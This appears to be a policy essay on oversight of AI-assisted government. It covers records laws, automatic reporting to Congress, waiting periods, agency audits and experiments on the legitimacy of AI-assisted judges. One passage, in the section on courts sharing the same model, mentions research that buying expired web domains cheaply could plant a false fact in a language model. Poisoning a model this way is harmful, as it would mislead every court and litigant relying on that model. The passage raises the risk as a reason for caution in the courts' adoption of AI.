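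The main objection to logging is that it could make officials reluctant to use AI. Forethought takes this seriously, partly because democracies also have to compete with foreign governments, and prefers safeguards that reduce capacity only slightly. Officials might also switch to personal phones for anything embarrassing, leaving mostly harmless work in the logs.

A law on records also has to work even when the executive doesn't accept it. The Presidential Records Act covers White House records, and a different law covers agency records. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional. Days later the White House counsel issued weaker guidance that covered only emails and text messages. On 20 May Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to keep their official records, including messages on private services. Polantz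 and Sneed (2026), in *Judge halts White House's rollback of presidential records-retention policies*, report that he placed no restrictions directly on the president or vice president.

The court acted within about two months of the legal opinion, which is fast, but a judge can't restore any messages deleted in the meantime. A single presidential AI model of the kind DiNapoli describes would probably produce presidential records, so its logs would have the weaker protection. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring agencies to copy their logs daily to an archive outside the executive branch, though the president would surely challenge this in court.

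### Reports that nobody has to request

Logs help only if someone reads them. The research agenda in Lawfare includes open questions about whether government AI could send real-time updates to congressional committees, comply with their subpoenas automatically, or report abuses by itself. Forethought similarly suggests that AI could flag suspicious behaviour to a committee or to a court like the one that approves intelligence surveillance. Such reporting would let overseers notice problems within minutes instead of months, but nobody has shown that it works in a government.

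Much of the burden would fall on the overseers. If a million AI agents each raised one warning a year, a committee would receive about 2,700 a day. A second AI system could sort them, but it might discard an important one. The committee's majority could also ignore warnings that embarrassed a president from its own party. Sending every warning to the minority party as well would help, because the minority has a reason to read them.

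Presidents would object that officials can't think freely if every draft and question goes straight to their political opponents. This is a reasonable worry about early drafts, and courts have long given presidents some protection for confidential advice. The objection is much weaker for completed actions. A system that reported each cancelled grant or dismissal when it took effect would reveal little about anyone's advice and would still let lawyers get to court sooner.

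The Lawfare agenda also asks whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically. If software cancels the grants, a judge's order could become an instruction that stops it from canceling the plaintiffs' grants. This would shorten the last of the four delays, which better tools for judges can't do. It has the same weakness as law-following AI, because somebody has to decide what the order means and turn it into instructions. It would do less for a detainee, because a guard would still have to release them.

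### Waiting periods and faster courts

A waiting period before grant cancellations or mass dismissals would have precedents in American law. Under the Congressional Review Act, for example, most major regulations can't take effect for 60 days.

The cost is that lawful actions wait as well. A rough test is that a waiting period is worthwhile if:

*chance the action is unlawful × chance a court stops it in time × harm avoided > cost of the delay*

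Suppose that 5 percent of mass grant cancellations are unlawful, that a court would stop 60 percent of those during the waiting period, and that stopping one avoids $100 million of harm. The waiting period then prevents an average of $3 million of harm per cancellation, which would justify a delay that costs $1 million but not one that costs $10 million. Waiting does far more harm when the action is disaster relief or an urgent drug recall, so the law would need exceptions, and presidents would try to fit other actions into them.

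Who benefits from delay also depends on what happens when time runs out. The 1974 budget law lets a president withhold money for up to 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. The Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion of it frozen while a lawsuit continued. Congress had meant the deadline to protect its decisions, but inaction now favoured the president.

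German law gives courts time in another way. When someone challenges an official decision that affects them, such as an order to demolish a building, the challenge normally suspends the decision until the authorities or a court have dealt with it. This gives the agency a reason to want a quick ruling, unlike an American agency that can carry on in the meantime.

Automatic suspension also rewards people who sue only to cause delay. German legislators have removed it for wind turbines and some other projects because lawsuits were holding them up, and the German rule has long had exceptions for taxes and urgent police orders. An American version would need similar limits, perhaps applying only to irreversible actions and only for the two or three weeks a judge needs to consider interim relief. AI could help most here by preparing the file quickly, since the judge would have a deadline.

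Deadlines can also stop an executive agency from keeping a case out of court. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let people who report dangers at AI companies complain to the Department of Labor if their employer retaliates. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, a long wait for someone who has lost her job, the worker could take the case to federal court. Asterisk favours this design because an unfriendly department couldn't stall indefinitely, but notes that the department could still rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline.

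### Caputo's dossier, trigger and audits

Caputo proposes three changes to administrative law that would make agencies document and test their AI systems. Courts would then review the testing, which they can understand better than they can understand the systems.

| Proposal | What the agency does | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and System Dossier | Records what the system does, its data, test results, changes and who is responsible | Staff time for every important system | More paperwork, which agencies may fill in carelessly |
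| Model-change trigger | Gives public notice and an explanation when an update significantly changes results or reasoning | Slower updates, including useful ones | Officials can divide a large change into small ones |
| Deference to audit | Has its systems independently audited, and in return courts presume that the technical work is reasonable | Expert auditors, who are scarce | Judges may trust a weak audit |

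The dossier would become part of the official record that a judge reads when someone challenges a decision. That would give it more force than today's reporting rules, which agencies often fail to follow. A person who loses a pension could argue in court that the agency never tested the system on cases like hers. Companies may refuse to disclose how their models work, so Caputo would let judges and the challenger's experts see that information in confidence.

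The trigger needs a threshold that the agency sets in advance. Suppose a system approves 40 percent of disability claims, and any update that moves the rate by 5 points requires public notice. An update that lowers the rate to 38 percent would not require notice, even though it would mean 20,000 fewer approvals per million applicants. Three such updates would lower the rate to 34 percent without requiring notice. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the last one it told the public about. It could run both versions on the same past cases before release, which would also show whether the change affected some groups more than others.

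Under deference to audit, an agency would earn the court's trust by showing that independent experts had checked its system. The court would still hear evidence of a specific flaw that the auditors missed. Reusing one audit across many decisions would keep the cost per decision down. A $2 million audit would add $2 to each decision if it covered a million of them, and 20 cents if it covered ten million.

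That saving depends on how often the system changes. An agency that adopted a new model every seven weeks and had to audit each one in full would need about seven audits a year, costing $14 million in total. Caputo acknowledges that his proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the systems' complexity, because the dossier would then be one more layer of procedure.

Most of the auditors Caputo proposes also work for the executive. They include units inside each agency, inspectors general, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a central office that might sit in the White House budget office. The president can dismiss or overrule nearly all of them. GAO is more independent, but its staff is shrinking, and Caputo acknowledges that it would need more money and expertise. If judges presumed that an agency's system was sound because the president's own staff had approved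 it, the executive could become harder to check than it is now. Judges should probably give much more weight to an audit by GAO or another auditor the president can't dismiss.

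## Do AI-assisted judging and legislating remain legitimate?

Judges and legislators can probably use AI and remain legitimate if they still make the decisions themselves and can explain them. Their signature on a decision is poor evidence that they made it themselves. In experiments, people accept an AI's recommendation as fair once a judge has approved it, even if the judge barely looked at it.

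Legitimacy matters to the oversight-lag argument because overseers can keep up most easily by leaving more of their work to AI. Courts have no army, so they depend on officials and the public believing that a ruling deserves obedience. A court that used AI to rule within an hour could be weaker if an agency could plausibly say that no judge had thought about the case.

The executive's own legitimacy is at stake too, since people tolerate powerful agencies partly because courts can review them. Caputo cites the legal scholar Louis Jaffe, who in 1965 called judicial review "the necessary condition" for administrative power that claims to be legitimate.

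### Valid, legitimate and accepted

People use "legitimate" in at least three senses.

| Sense | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal validity | Did a body with the authority to decide follow the required procedure? | Constitutions, statutes and rulings |
| Moral legitimacy | Do people have good reason to treat the decision as binding, even if they think it wrong? | Argument about what justifies power |
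| Public acceptance | Do people in fact see the decision as fair, and obey it? | Surveys, experiments and behaviour |

A law can be legally valid even when its moral legitimacy is in doubt. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed what Schneier and Sanders call the first law written entirely by AI. A councillor had asked ChatGPT to write a law that would stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters, and he told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after they had passed it. The law was valid because the council had the authority to pass it. Its moral legitimacy is more debatable because the councillors had read and approved the text but wrongly assumed that a colleague had thought it through. The council's president first called it a dangerous precedent, but later came to see it as a trend.

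### What people are supposed to add

Human decision-makers can be held accountable for the reasons they give. A judge signs an opinion and can be criticised for it, and voters can remove a legislator whose arguments they reject. In his 2025 paper on delegating governance to AI, Caputo suggests that AI systems should have to give reasons for their decisions, as American agencies must, and that an accountable person may still need to make the final decision.

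People also expect a hearing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought courts differ from other ways of settling disputes in letting the parties present evidence and arguments for a ruling in their favour. On his view, if a machine can't respond to reasons, an automated court is a contradiction in terms. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, values hearings because they treat people as having their own view of how the law applies to them.

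Legislatures add deliberation among representatives. A bill's sponsor has to defend it to opponents who know different places and answer to different voters. Disagreement among judges plays a similar role in courts, because a dissent or a conflicting ruling from another court can expose a mistake.

Some of these ideas assume that law comes from people. Kolt expects AI agents that write and interpret law to challenge theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins.

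### How much of this is already fiction?

A sceptic can reply that much of this human contribution is a polite fiction. Law clerks draft many judicial opinions, and staff or professional drafters write most bills. The attorneys who review default judgments in Los Angeles spend four minutes on each. Even the reasons that judges publish may not be the ones that moved them. Eric Posner, who argued with Adrian Vermeule that law barely constrains presidents, calls this the "paradox of the official story", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

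Accuracy and speed can also make a decision legitimate. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy based on citizens' participation and legitimacy based on good results. A detainee deported before a judge reaches his case has had neither. If AI could have got him a ruling within a week, it is hard to see how making him wait for a slower, fully human process showed him more respect.

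The comparison with law clerks is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI drafting is wrong in itself. But clerks differ from chatbots in important ways. A judge chooses her clerks and can ask them why they wrote something, and a clerk can object if he thinks the judge is about to do something unlawful. Thousands of judges could also use the same model, whereas each now has different clerks.

Posner points out that the plausible legal arguments a model produces may not be what led it to its answer. Caputo thinks, however, that techniques for examining a model's internal workings, or monitoring the reasoning it writes down, could eventually give a better guarantee of its real reasons than courts get from human officials. If those techniques became reliable, an AI's reasons would be easier to verify than a judge's, but a judge's signed opinion would still give the public someone to hold responsible.

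### Experiments in which AI decides

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports an early experiment on public acceptance of AI judging, run in September 2020, before ChatGPT existed. In it, 1,710 American adults read a story about a man who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, depending on the version. He lost in every version. The experiment randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the facts. The story described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

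On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points less fair than the human's (margin of error about 0.28 to 0.66). A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points on average, and reasoning that people could follow raised them by 0.305. If these effects add together, people would rate an algorithm that offered both slightly higher than a human who offered neither. This matters mainly for decisions that officials now make on paper without much explanation, because most courts already give reasons.

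Chen and colleagues also looked at why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John or let him speak. This analysis was exploratory, but it supports the sceptic's claim that good results confer legitimacy, at least in the sense of public acceptance.

Giving better reasons also makes decisions seem fairer outside the courts. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this in an experiment with 4,250 participants, using public decisions such as assigning refugees to regions and children to daycare places. Reasons tailored to the individual raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and closed most of the gap between the two.

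Some experiments test how AI decides cases rather than what the public thinks of it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came in four versions, with a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant and a lower-court ruling that either followed precedent or departed from it. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges were swayed by sympathy but not by precedent, while law students in the earlier experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Changing the model's instructions did not make its decisions more like the judges'.

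This result is for GPT-4o, an old model released in 2024, and only about eight judges saw each version. But Posner reported a similar pattern in an April 2026 lecture. In a test about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case, human judges answered inconsistently and sometimes made errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

Posner doubts that strict consistency makes a good judge, and asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Consistency might still be welcome in a court that has to rule against a popular president.

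A language model's consistent answers can also hide the choices a judge makes in wording the question. Coan and Surden (2025) warn about the "seeming neutrality and objectivity" of a model's legal analysis. For example, a judge who asks whether a statute "permits" an action may get a different answer from one who asks whether the statute "clearly authorises" it, and choosing between those questions is part of the judge's job.

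### Experiments in which AI assists

None of the court rules compared earlier lets AI decide alone, so experiments on AI assistance are more relevant to real courts. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two, with 7,651 participants in total. The experiments compared a human, an algorithm, and a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. They also varied whether the human reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, as Hermstrüwer explained before a seminar on the study (*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, 2026).

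People again rated the algorithm alone as less fair. Adding a human removed the gap, and for most people a brief review worked as well as a thorough one. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment in which people also judged decisions by a human and AI together much as they judged human decisions.

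These participants rated invented cases in which they had nothing to lose. We also can't tell from these scenarios whether an agency would obey an AI-assisted order against itself. American results may not apply elsewhere either. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) find that terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" mean different things in Chinese courts than in American, British and Australian ones.

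The largest test in real courts comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected to Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 got the tool and a course on using it, 180 got the tool and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course.

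The researchers estimate that a district where about a fifth of the judges had the tool and the specific training closed 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals did not rise. The estimate is much better evidence that AI can speed up courts than anything from Brazil, where courts adopted AI without a comparison group.

But the true effect is probably smaller. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them must have closed almost a third more cases. Yet they sent the tool only about 212 prompts each over some 40 weeks. An average judge would decide about 1,000 cases in that time, so they can't have used it in much more than a fifth of their cases. The estimate also compares districts over time, with only one year of data after the training began, and may include the effects of other changes.

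It is too early to know whether the faster rulings were right. Mehmood and colleagues expect it will be years before higher courts have reversed enough of them to measure. In the meantime, they had an AI model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in 59 percent of comparisons for trained users of the tool and 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample together agreed with the model about 70 percent of the time. An AI model might rate writing higher when another AI has polished it.

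The chat records show how assistance can turn into delegation. Nearly 60 percent of prompts asked for information about law or procedure. But in about a fifth, judges asked the tool to do work central to their job, such as assessing the right outcome or writing an order with little input from them. A litigant could not tell which kind of help the judge had used.

There seems to be less experimental evidence about lawmakers. In a 2020 study, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about decisions in the European Union. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone on process and results, but lower on how far citizens could take part. The study predates modern chatbots, and the AI in it had little in common with the tools that congressional staff now use to draft amendments.

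### The weakness of human sign-off

Human sign-off is the usual safeguard when courts and agencies use AI. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider an algorithm's risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence.

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly can't perform the required oversight, and that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt because a human appears to be in charge. The 2026 experiment supports the second point. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", meaning that token human oversight makes a bad automated process look legitimate.

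Suppose AI drafts 1,000 rulings and 50 of them are wrong. A careful judge who catches 60 percent of the errors leaves 20 wrong rulings, and a hurried one who catches 10 percent leaves 45. If the public trusts both judges equally, the hurried one has little reason to slow down.

People often defer to automated advice. From 2014 Poland used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They said that they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors, though the low rate of changes could also mean that the system was good. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

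Officials don't always defer to software. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, found that judges changed their decisions at first but gradually returned to their old habits. Unlike the Polish clerks, the judges had secure authority and long experience of making these decisions without a computer.

A rising workload probably makes judges more likely to defer to AI. Pakistani judges reported spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing and deciding about 115 cases a month, or roughly 37 minutes per case. If AI doubled the number of cases and the hours stayed the same, each case would get about 18 minutes. That might be enough if AI had saved time by typing up a decision the judge had already made, but it would be much less reassuring if the judge had to spend those minutes finding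 out what the AI had decided. At the software company in He's study, reviewers faced with more changes mostly approved them without comment.

Green would require agencies to show that people can oversee a particular algorithm before they adopt it, and then let the public review the case for using it. Courts could apply the same test to themselves at little cost and without harming anyone. They could insert errors into drafts for closed cases, ask judges to review the drafts at normal speed, and count how many errors the judges catch.

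Training may help too. In Pakistan, the judges who took the course on JudgeGPT used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to verify. Caputo raises the stricter option of reserving some decisions for people. His examples include the military use of autonomous AI. A court could similarly require judges to write the central reasoning themselves when they rule on detention or block a government programme.

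### The same model in every court

If every court and parliament relied on the same few models, their checks might no longer be independent. The chance that two overseers both miss an unlawful action is:

*chance both miss it = chance the first misses it × chance the second misses it, given that the first did*

Suppose a trial judge and an appeals court each miss one unlawful action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one unlawful action in a hundred gets past both. If the appeals court misses half of what the trial judge missed, because both used similar tools, five in a hundred get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, ten in a hundred do, and the appeal catches nothing the trial judge missed.

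Buying AI models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The likely causes, such as overlapping training data, would also affect legal work, though legal disputes differ from test questions.

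Someone could also plant an error. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited Google research suggesting that spending $60 on expired web domains could be enough to plant a false fact in a model. Developers may since have made this harder, but one successful attempt could mislead every court that used the model.

If courts all used the same AI tools, they could also lose a signal that a legal question needs review. The US Supreme Court often takes a case because appeals courts have disagreed, as they did over detaining immigrants without bond. If every appeals court had asked the same model and followed its answer, that disagreement might never have appeared. Kolt warns that AI agents could make legal doctrine "increasingly centralized and brittle."

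Human judges share errors too, since they attend similar law schools and follow the same precedents. Some uniformity is also desirable, because a detainee's freedom shouldn't depend on which judge gets his case. Caputo notes that people can often correct an algorithm once they find a problem, while a biased official may be impossible to correct. But somebody has to find the problem first, which is more likely if some judges decide without the common tool.

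### Spreading power

Schneier and Sanders propose that democracies use AI in ways that decentralise power instead of concentrating it, so they worry about one company's product spreading through a whole judiciary.

In legislatures, Schneier and Sanders's principle concerns who controls the tool. If members use AI mainly to turn the wishes of party leaders or interest groups into bills, they give up their own power. But a member who controls a trustworthy tool can use it to turn her principles into legislative language without relying on lobbyists. Schneier and Sanders also want legislators to use AI to hear from more citizens, and mention that the Scottish Parliament is funding open tools for public deliberation.

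The principle is harder to apply when a legislature depends on the executive for its tools. Schneier and Sanders report that the French government built a model to help Parliament consider amendments. Members who had only the government's summary of an amendment might not notice if it played down an effect the government disliked. A second summary from a tool that Parliament controlled would make this easier to spot.

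Decentralisation also conflicts with security and cost. Each tool has to be checked to make sure it won't leak sealed files or invent cases, and a small court can't do that for every product a judge might like. Court administrators therefore tend to approve a short list, which pushes judges towards the same models. Administrators could approve several models from different companies and have judges decide some randomly chosen cases without AI. Comparing those rulings with the others would show whether the tools were pushing judges in one direction, though people whose cases were decided without AI might wait longer.
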